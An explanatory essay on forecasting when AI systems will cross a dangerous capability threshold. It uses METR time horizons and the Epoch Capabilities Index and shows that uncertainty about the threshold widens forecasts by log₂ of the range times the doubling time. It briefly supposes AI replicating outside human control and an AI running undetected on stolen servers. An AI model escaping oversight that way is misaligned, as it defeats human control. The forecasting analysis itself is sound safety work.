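# How uncertainty about where a dangerous AI capability level lies widens forecasts of when it will be crossed

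## What does it take to forecast when AI will cross a danger threshold?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may gain dangerous abilities, such as developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons autonomously or replicating themselves outside human control (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). Many leading developers have committed to tying their safeguards to measured capabilities, so the people who must prepare those safeguards want to know how much time is left. A common way to estimate this is to extrapolate a measure of capability that has risen steadily for some years and find the date at which it reaches the level where the danger begins.

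A forecast of when AI will cross a danger threshold needs a capability scale, which is a number that rises as systems get better. It also needs the present level, which is the best current estimate of where the leading systems stand on that scale, and the trend, which is the rate at which that level has been rising. Finally, it needs the danger threshold, which is the level on the scale at which a specified danger begins. The gap is the distance from the present level to the threshold, and the crossing date is the date on which the trend closes that gap. Forecasters can get the present level and the trend from tests of existing systems, but they have to estimate the threshold by other means because it lies above every system tested so far.

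### The time horizon

The best-known scale is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The success rate is 50% unless another is given.

One of METR's tasks is to write a short Python program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files. Kwa and colleagues list this task at 56 minutes, the time it takes a person who knows the field but has never seen the project.

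To get such figures, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times (the nth root of the product of all n times), which one very slow attempt raises less than it would an ordinary average. The first version of the suite had 170 tasks, from one-second multiple-choice questions to programming jobs of around 30 hours. For that version, people made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

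Then the AI systems try. METR connects each model to software through which it can run commands, starts six independent runs of every task, and scores the results automatically. Success becomes rarer as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline, with the logarithm of human time along the horizontal axis. *Think Fast* (2026), which applies the method to models that answer without writing out their reasoning, gives the formula. With logarithms to base 2 it is:

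success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. At that value, a system with a four-hour horizon should write the data-conversion program in about 78% of its attempts and finish a 16-hour task in about 23%.

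A four-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person four hours. It does not mean that a system can run unattended for four hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do. The times are for people new to the work, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

A 50% success rate can be an average over some tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues more generally that results from many different tasks cannot separate how the risk of failure changes within a task from how the tasks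 differ from one another. It makes this point against analysts who read the curve as a risk of failure for each minute of work.

A forecast must measure the present level and the danger threshold at the same success rate. If a danger begins when systems can do month-long work with 80% reliability, the forecast must start from the current 80% horizon, the length of task that systems complete 80% of the time. Starting from the 50% horizon would make the gap to the threshold more than two doublings too short.

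### Why a steady doubling makes a straight line

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's rounded estimates of how long a task each AI model could do. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. On a linear chart where 12 hours is a metre high, GPT-3.5 would sit less than a millimetre above the baseline.

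A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so the step from 30 seconds to one minute is as tall as the step from six hours to twelve. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore forms a straight line, whose steepness depends only on the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. METR chose this shape because exponential growth fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

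Equal steps up the chart may not be equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises almost in proportion to that logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is fairly reassuring for forecasts that start from several hours, because the leading systems are already past the flat stretch. They could not tell from their data whether the proportion holds for tasks that take weeks or months.

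*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update, which has since moved to longer tasks. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. A scale built from software tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor measure of a danger that depends on judgment.

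Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains a different scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model. Models rank higher for doing better on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI calls an ECI score "an abstract number" that needs translating back into expected benchmark scores. In one of its examples, a version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI of 138.8 points solved 8% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and a version of GPT-5 mini with 142.0 points solved 19%.

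### From the gap to a date

With the threshold and the present level on one scale, the crossing date follows from a short calculation. Divide the danger threshold by the present level, count how many doublings that ratio contains, and multiply by the doubling time:

crossing date = today + doubling time × log₂(danger threshold / present level)

The base-2 logarithm of a ratio is the number of doublings needed to grow by that ratio. For example, log₂ 8 is 3 because three doublings turn 1 into 8. Let L₀ be the present level, L₁ the danger threshold and D the doubling time in months. After m months the level has doubled m/D times and is L₀ × 2^(m/D). Setting this equal to L₁ and taking logarithms gives m = D × log₂(L₁/L₀).

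Suppose the present level is 8 hours, one working day, and the danger begins at 2,000 hours, one work-year. That is 250 times the present level, or about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256). At 3.6 months per doubling, the crossing is about 29 months away (8 × 3.6 = 28.8). These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 above 8 hours, with a wide margin of error, and 3.6 months is a little shorter than the published doubling times, which range from about seven months in Kwa and colleagues to four in Newsroom America.

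*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes this kind of projection by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons and extending it to a human workday, workweek, work-month and work-year. The round numbers above give the following results for the later steps.

| Level | Human time | Multiple of 8 hours | Doublings | Months from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
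| Workweek | 40 hours | 5 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Work-month | 167 hours | 21 | 4.4 | 16 |
| Work-year | 2,000 hours | 250 | 8.0 | 29 |

A work-year is twelve times as long as a work-month, but the trend reaches it only 13 months later. Raising or lowering the threshold by a given factor adds or removes the same number of doublings wherever the threshold lies. Changing the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. At 7.2 months per doubling, the work-year would be 58 months away.

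On the ECI, the gap is the threshold score minus the current score, and the wait is that gap divided by the points gained per month. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, one doubling of the 80% time horizon went with about five ECI points. Eight doublings would then be about 40 points. Naam thinks such conversions greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research work, so the rule is safer for converting between benchmark scales than for forecasting when AI will become dangerous.

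### Intervals and orders of magnitude

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so a careful forecast is a range. A 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, so the forecaster sees a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. The standard deviation measures the same spread with a single number, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If the forecast follows a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, and the 90% interval is 3.3 standard deviations wide.

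In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as around 15 and her 80th as around 40. By March she thought these figures were much too conservative. On a logarithmic scale the range is nearly symmetric, with about 0.7 doublings on each side of the median. If her beliefs followed a bell curve on that scale, its standard deviation would be about 0.84 doublings, and her 90% interval would have run from about 9 hours to 63. That is much wider than her 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours, though both describe the same beliefs. Published ranges need the same kind of conversion before anyone compares them, because *Think Fast* reports 95% intervals and *The Customer Is the Builder* reports 90% ones.

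An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings, but calling a threshold "uncertain by an order of magnitude" is ambiguous. If the best guess is one work-month (167 hours), the phrase can mean that the top of the range is ten times the bottom, so the threshold lies between about 53 and 528 hours, or from a little over a week's work to about three months'. It can also mean that the guess may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The top of the range is then a hundred times the bottom, and the threshold lies between 17 and 1,670 hours, or from two days' work to ten months'.

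The tenfold range spans 3.3 doublings and the hundredfold range spans 6.6, twice as many. If each is a 90% interval of a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is about one doubling for the tenfold range and about two for the hundredfold range.

Projections from the time-horizon trend usually leave out uncertainty about where the threshold lies. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a work-month and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples the measured models 10,000 times and reports how far the crossing dates scatter. Both use target levels that are exact by definition, such as a work-month of 167 hours, but a danger threshold is known only as a range.

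Kwa and colleagues were not very concerned about errors of this size. They wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that can do a large share of software tasks that take days or weeks. Naam remarks that under exponential growth a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings, but the entire gap in the worked case above was eight doublings. If the trend were perfectly smooth, everyone agreed on the present level, and the doubling time never changed, how well would anyone know the crossing date?

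## How many months does a tenfold uncertainty about the threshold add?

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months on a perfectly smooth trend grows tenfold in 12 months. A tenfold range for the danger threshold therefore produces a 12-month range for the crossing date. For example, if a forecaster cannot tell whether a danger begins at a time horizon of 53 hours or 528 hours, the trend will reach the higher threshold a year after the lower one.

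### Why the distance to the threshold drops out

Suppose the threshold lies between a low value T₁ and a high value T₂. With a present level L₀ and a doubling time D, the trend reaches the two values after m₁ and m₂ months:

m₁ = D × log₂(T₁/L₀)

m₂ = D × log₂(T₂/L₀)

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so both lines contain the same term, log₂ L₀. It cancels when one line is subtracted from the other:

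m₂ − m₁ = D × log₂(T₂/T₁) = D × log₂ k

If the top of the threshold range is k times the bottom, this uncertainty widens the range of forecast crossing dates by log₂ k times the doubling time, however far away the threshold is.

If the present level is 8 hours, a threshold of 53 hours is 2.7 doublings away and one of 528 hours is 6.0 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the trend reaches them after 9.8 and 21.8 months. If the present level were only one hour, both dates would be three doublings (10.8 months) later but still 12 months apart. A range from 530 to 5,280 hours would also give dates 12 months apart.

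Measured by ratio, the middle of the range from 53 to 528 hours is 167 hours, or one work-month. That is about 3.2 times the bottom of the range, and the top is about 3.2 times the middle. The trend takes six months to cross each half, although the lower half spans 114 hours of task length and the upper half spans 361.

The number of months added grows with the logarithm of the threshold's range, so it rises more slowly as the range widens. Going from a tenfold to a twentyfold range adds one more doubling time, or 3.6 months, and it takes a hundredfold range to double the 12 months to 24. A threefold range still adds almost half as many months as a tenfold one.

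### What a factor costs at the measured doubling times

The 3.6 months is close to the doubling time of 109 days that METR's first task suite gave for models released since 2024. In January 2026 METR published new estimates from a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. The new doubling times were 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 196 days for the full series. The full-series estimate uses horizons from the old suite for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR had not rerun on the new one.

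With an average month of 30.4 days, a given range for the threshold costs the following number of months:

| Doubling time | Models | Threefold range | Tenfold range | Hundredfold range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024, new suite | 4.6 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 109 days (3.6 months) | since 2024, old suite | 5.7 | 12.0 | 23.9 |
| 131 days | since 2023, new suite | 6.8 | 14.3 | 28.6 |
| 196 days | full series, both suites | 10.2 | 21.4 | 42.8 |

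A best guess that may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction needs the hundredfold column.

At the four months per doubling that Newsroom America gave, a tenfold uncertainty about the threshold adds about 13 months to the forecast range. The same uncertainty could add anywhere from under ten months to almost two years, depending on which stretch of METR's data a forecaster trusts.

Small errors in the doubling time matter much less than the choice of which stretch of the trend to use. METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The months added by a tenfold range change by the same percentage, which is at most a little over a month at 3.6 months per doubling.

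The January figures also need a small correction. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. Because the fix lowers recent horizons more than early ones, it makes the trend line less steep. The corrected doubling times should therefore be slightly longer than those in the table, and a tenfold uncertainty should add slightly more months.

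The hundredfold difference that Naam counts as only seven doublings adds between 19 and 43 months at the four doubling times above. How much the added months matter depends on what the forecast is for. If it only needs to show whether a capability will arrive within a decade, a tenfold error is tolerable at any of these speeds. But if a developer needs a year to build a safeguard, a tenfold error can use up the whole year.

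### The chance of crossing by each quarter

A range gives an earliest and a latest plausible date but no probabilities for the dates in between. To get those, the forecaster has to estimate how likely each part of the range is.

A bell curve on a logarithmic scale is a convenient way to describe uncertainty about the threshold. If the top of the 90% interval is ten times the bottom, the interval spans 3.32 doublings. The standard deviation is then 1.01 doublings, or 3.6 months at 3.6 months per doubling. With an exact trend, each threshold corresponds to one date and each doubling takes the same time, so the crossing date also follows a bell curve.

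Let the present level be 8 hours and the best guess for the threshold be one work-month, 167 hours. The median gap is then 4.4 doublings and the median wait 15.8 months. The chance that the crossing has happened by month m is

P(m) = Φ((m − 15.8) / 3.6)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given number of standard deviations. For a tenfold interval (53 to 528 hours) and a hundredfold one (17 to 1,670 hours) around the same best guess, the chances are:

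| Months from today | Time horizon on the trend | Chance of having crossed, tenfold interval | Chance of having crossed, hundredfold interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 hours | under 1% | 4% |
| 6 | 25 hours | under 1% | 9% |
| 9 | 45 hours | 3% | 18% |
| 12 | 81 hours | 15% | 30% |
| 15 | 144 hours | 42% | 46% |
| 18 | 256 hours | 73% | 62% |
| 21 | 456 hours | 92% | 76% |
| 24 | 813 hours | 99% | 87% |
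| 27 | 1,450 hours | over 99% | 94% |
| 30 | 2,580 hours | over 99% | 97% |

Each percentage is the probability that the threshold lies below the horizon in the same row. At month 12, for instance, the forecaster gives a 15% probability that the danger begins below 81 hours. The example treats the future path of AI progress as known, so all of the spread comes from not knowing where the threshold is.

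With the tenfold interval, 58% of the probability falls between months 12 and 18. The hundredfold interval has the same median, nearly 16 months, but it gives a 9% chance of a crossing within six months, which the tenfold interval all but rules out. A developer that wants to be 90% confident of being ready in time has 11 months to prepare with the tenfold interval and about six and a half with the hundredfold one.

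The bell curve favours the middle of the range, which a forecaster may have no reason to do. Suppose instead that every doubling between 53 and 528 hours is equally likely, with no chance of a threshold outside that range. The chance of having crossed is then 18% at month 12, 43% at month 15 and 69% at month 18, all within a few points of the bell curve's figures. The two distributions differ more in the tails, because the flat one gives no chance of a crossing by month 9 and the bell curve gives 3%. A forecaster with only a rough range can therefore estimate the chances for the middle quarters with some confidence, but the chance of an early crossing depends heavily on how certain the bottom of the range is.

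The bell curve is symmetric in doublings but skewed in hours. Its long tail of high values pulls the average threshold up to 213 hours, while the median is 167. Putting the average into the formula for the crossing date gives 17.0 months, which is more than a month too late. For the same reason, forecasters who pool thresholds from several experts should use the geometric mean of those thresholds to compute a date.

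### A faster trend narrows the interval

The same tenfold interval produces different forecasts depending on how fast capability grows. The last column gives the chance that the threshold is crossed within 12 months, before a developer that needs a year to build its safeguards has finished them.

| Doubling time | Median wait | 90% interval for the crossing | Width | Chance of crossing within 12 months |
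|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 12.8 months | 8.0 to 17.7 months | 9.7 months | 39% |
| 3.6 months | 15.8 months | 9.8 to 21.8 months | 12.0 months | 15% |
| 131 days | 18.9 months | 11.7 to 26.0 months | 14.3 months | 6% |
| 196 days | 28.2 months | 17.5 to 38.9 months | 21.4 months | under 1% |

At 89 days per doubling, the interval is less than half as wide as at 196 days. The forecaster knows just as much about the threshold in both cases, and the interval is narrower only because the trend passes through the uncertain range faster. The trend also reaches that range sooner, so the narrowest interval comes with the highest chance of being caught unprepared.

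The relative uncertainty, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, does not depend on the doubling time. It is 23% in all four rows because the standard deviation (1.01 doublings) and the mean gap (4.4 doublings) are both multiplied by the same doubling time. When two forecasts of this kind differ in width, dividing each width by that forecast's mean wait shows whether one forecaster claims to know the threshold more precisely.

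### A nearer threshold does not

Many forecasts become more precise as the event approaches, but uncertainty about the threshold does not shrink in this way. A driver who is unsure of the average speed on a road can misjudge the arrival time by an hour at the start of a long journey and by only a few minutes near the end, because the error applies to the distance that remains. Not knowing where the threshold lies is more like not knowing which of several exits to take, since the exits stay the same distance apart however close the driver gets.

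In the worked case, suppose 7.2 months pass and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing from 8 hours to 32. The median wait falls from 15.8 months to 8.6. The 90% interval now runs from 2.6 to 14.6 months, so it is still 12 months wide. Uncertainty relative to the time left has nearly doubled, from 23% to 42%, even though every measurement in those 7.2 months fell exactly on the trend line.

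This changes once the present level is inside the range, provided someone can tell whether the danger has begun. If the horizon has reached 167 hours and the danger is demonstrably absent, the lower half of the distribution is ruled out. The remaining 90% interval runs from about a week to 7.1 months ahead, a width of 6.9 months.

As quarters pass without a crossing, the interval narrows, but the chance of a crossing in the next quarter rises, at least for a forecaster who keeps a bell curve over the threshold. At the start, the forecaster gives a 31% chance that the crossing will fall between months 15 and 18. If it has not happened by month 15, that chance rises to 54%, because the probability assigned to earlier quarters shifts to later ones. Without a way to detect the danger, the forecaster cannot rule out any part of the range, so the interval stays 12 months wide even after part of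 it has passed.

### On a scale that rises by points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures progress in points added, so the rule needs no logarithm. The spread in years is the uncertainty about the threshold, in points, divided by the points gained per year.

Multiplying scores makes no sense on such a scale. Ten times the 142.0 points of the GPT-5 mini version mentioned earlier would be 1,420 points, about 90 years away at 14 points a year. Forecasters have to state their uncertainty in points instead. Ten points is a fair amount, roughly three times the difference between that model and the GPT-5 nano version, which solved less than half as many of the hard mathematics problems in Epoch AI's example.

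*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's internal measurements, gives two rates of progress. Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Ten points of uncertainty about the threshold add 8.6 months at the first rate and 7.3 at the second. At 15 points a year, a round number between the two, they add 8 months.

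Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, has risen much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and found that the AECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a wide margin of error. The annual figure of 29 points comes from a forum user, dprkay (2026), who was discussing METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*. The two figures are consistent, since 29 divided by 1.9 is about 15 points a year for the earlier period.

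At 29 points a year, ten points of uncertainty about the threshold add only 4.1 months of uncertainty about when it will be crossed. dprkay used the same division to show that differences of 1.6 to 1.7 points between pairs of Anthropic models amounted to three weeks of progress. The 4.1-month figure applies to Anthropic's models and a threshold stated in AECI points. Using it for a threshold on Epoch AI's index would mean assuming that a point is worth the same on both indexes and that the rest of the industry's models improve as fast as Anthropic's.

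An uncertainty of ten ECI points is also much smaller than a tenfold uncertainty in the time horizon. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so ten points correspond to a factor of four, and a factor of ten to about 17 points. At 14 points a year, that rise takes a little over 14 months. METR's doubling time of 131 days gives almost the same result for a tenfold range, 14.3 months, though it is based on 50% horizons.

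## Why do estimates of the danger level differ by a factor of ten or more?

A tenfold range for the danger threshold is narrow compared with those in published forecasts. Forecasters have worked hardest on one milestone, an AI that can take over the programming at a leading AI company, because such an AI could speed up all later AI progress. In a 2025 forecast, two co-authors differed by a factor of 80 on the time horizon such an AI would need, and each gave a range that spanned a factor of more than 200.

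### The horizons that forecasters require

The simplest published requirement is METR's work-month, 167 hours at a 50% success rate. In a later note on the limits of its method, METR still counts the projected date for that level among its most important results, but it calls speculation about the effects of months-long or years-long horizons "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or a person who does the whole job alone. METR cannot tell which from its measurements, because it has no tasks with repeated human contact.

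*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives the requirement as a probability distribution. It estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough that 5% of the company's computing budget pays for 30 such agents per human research engineer. Leaving speed and cost aside, Lifland and Jurkovic gave the horizons below, all in working time and at 80% success. The last column shows how long a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would take to cross the interval.

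| Forecaster and scale | Median | 80% interval | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, METR's tasks | 1.5 months | 16 to 4,000 hours | 8.0 | 29 |
| Lifland, real work | 6 months | 1 week to 12 years | 9.2 | 33 |
| Lifland, METR's tasks | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | 13.8 | 50 |

If these beliefs follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% intervals are about 28% wider than the 80% ones. On METR's tasks, that makes them 37 months wide for Jurkovic and 64 months wide for Lifland.

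Lifland's two rows describe the same AI. He thought it would need to do six-month projects in a real company, and he multiplied that by 20 to convert it to METR's scale. METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, such as the lack of feedback on whether the work is going well. METR's human times also come from people who are new to the code, and in METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as people who knew the code. That factor alone accounts for 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 8 to 15 months, and the full factor of 20 accounts for almost 16 months. Lifland noted that familiarity should matter less on long projects, because a newcomer has time to learn. He conceded that 1,200 years sounds high, but he thought it plausible that METR's tasks differ enormously from real work.

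Jurkovic put the requirement much lower because METR's human testers, when scored like an AI, have a time horizon of only about 90 minutes. An AI could therefore outperform people at many coding tasks well before it reaches a horizon of months. He expected that an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. The two medians on METR's tasks are 6.3 doublings apart, so the two men would forecast crossings 23 months apart even if they agreed on everything else.

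Jurkovic and Lifland also set the threshold well above METR's work-month, which assumes 50% success. Their medians assume 80% success, and 80% horizons are about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so Jurkovic's median corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 1,250 hours and Lifland's to about 100,000 hours. The trend would reach these levels 10 and 33 months after it reaches a work-month.

### Skills that a time horizon leaves out

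Lifland gave more weight to another calculation, which lists the differences between benchmark tasks and real work. It starts with an AI that matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which people had up to eight hours each. The forecasters estimated how long it would take to get from that AI to one that can do tasks of a few weeks, then added time for each ability that the second AI might still lack. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied its own estimates.

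The forecasters stated these gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace of about 3.6 months per doubling, so dividing by 3.6 converts them to doublings. The table gives the forecasters' medians.

| Ability still to be gained | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 3 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
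| Skills specific to AI companies | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Total months | 16.6 | 24.5 | 61.9 |
| Total doublings | 4.6 | 6.8 | 17.2 |

The totals somewhat understate the median for the whole wait, because each gap has a long upper tail. For example, Lifland's 80% interval for working without feedback ran from 0.8 to 45 months.

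FutureSearch's total is 45 months longer than Jurkovic's, which would equal 12.6 doublings, or a factor of about 6,000, if the whole difference were about the required horizon. Dan Schwarz, who took part in the FutureSearch forecast, says the biggest dispute was over feedback. AI systems learn from human ratings, imitations of human ratings, or tests that a computer can run. Schwarz argues that if a software project takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce training examples or check the results, which would limit how fast they could build an AI for such projects. Lifland and Jurkovic expected an AI that can finish long projects to have already learned most of what it needs, since a long project contains many vague smaller tasks. If Schwarz is right, part of the gap is a fixed number of calendar months, which a shorter doubling time would not reduce.

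They disagreed about cost because they expected prices to fall at different rates. Lifland and Jurkovic relied on an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about fiftyfold a year, while FutureSearch expected closer to tenfold. A thirtyfold fall takes about 10 months at the higher rate and 18 at the lower. After the forecasters allowed for factors outside their models, their median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch.

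By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, was forecasting the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if that meant losing its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to anchor their forecast on how much AI speeds up coding. Only a few months earlier, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought was required from three years to one.

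The required time horizon could plausibly be infinite. An AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes could keep working on a project of any length, so there might be no length at which its success rate drops to one half. A trend with a constant doubling time never reaches an infinite horizon, so the formula gives no crossing date. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a possibility to which Lifland and Jurkovic gave probabilities of 45% and 40%, the trend reaches an infinite horizon in finite time. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all the doublings together take 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + … = 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that an AI as good as the best people could still have a finite horizon, because METR scores how often a system succeeds and even people succeed less often on longer tasks.

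### How often the system has to succeed

In May 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, about a fifth as long. For a threshold of a given number of hours, a system with these horizons is 2.4 doublings further away if the threshold requires 80% success instead of 50%, which adds 8.5 months. Naam gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would reduce the difference to about 7 months.

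Some dangers need more reliability than others. A criminal who can keep retrying an attack and loses little from each failure may be satisfied with one success in five. An AI that had to run on stolen servers for months without anyone noticing would have to make very few mistakes. The table applies METR's S-shaped curve, again with β at 0.6, to a danger that requires month-long tasks.

| Success rate required on 167-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Crossing date compared with the 50% case |
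|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34 hours | 8 months earlier |
| 50% | 167 hours | same |
| 80% | 830 hours | 8 months later |
| 95% | 5,000 hours | 18 months later |
| 98% | 15,000 hours | 23 months later |

The first and last rows are 8.8 doublings apart, or almost 32 months, although the task length is the same in every row. Two people could agree that the danger begins with month-long work and still forecast dates more than two and a half years apart.

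The last two rows extend the curve beyond what METR has measured. METR says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, but its curve has only two parameters and is not fitted separately at the high end. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The 20% row is uncertain for another reason. Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the outcomes vary, and GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its own horizon.

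The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that AI systems have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% and even more at 95%. This is a good reason to set a high threshold for a danger that depends on reliability. A high threshold postpones the crossing but does not rule it out, because METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher rates. For attacks that people can easily repeat, the 50% horizon may even make the danger look further away than it is.

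### What kind of work the danger involves

An AI system's time horizon varies with the kind of work, even at a fixed success rate. The widest published difference within software comes from *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an essay on software engineering (SWE) from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. It estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long as METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The author had expected a factor of about 4 and thinks well over 100 is plausible.

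A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or almost 16 months, and a factor of 100 is 24 months. If a danger requires a month of easily checked programming, the factor of 20 puts the threshold at about 8 hours on METR's scale, a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed. Redwood Research estimates that horizons are two or three times shorter than METR's on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, so a danger that requires a month of that work would begin at 330 to 500 hours on METR's scale. "A month of work" can therefore mean thresholds about 5.3 to 5.9 doublings apart, a gap of 19 to 21 months on the trend.

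Easy checking makes such a difference because the AI can write tests and keep improving its program until they pass. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them before they ruin the project. The author tried this on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, and the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well, it made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas. These are one researcher's judgments of a few projects, run with software he wrote for the purpose, so the factor of 20 is a rough guess, though the contrast between months and days is much harder to dismiss.

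Success at breaking into computer systems is relatively easy to check, since an attacker can usually tell whether an intrusion worked. Dangers that depend on judgment probably have much higher thresholds. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

Even AI research is too broad for a single threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents had success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If these tasks took people about the same amount of time and METR's curve applied to them, the difference between 79% and 25% would equal about four doublings, or 14.5 months.

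The differences are even larger outside programming and research. METR found that horizons for using a computer through its visual display were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, which puts them 19 to 24 months behind. It also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

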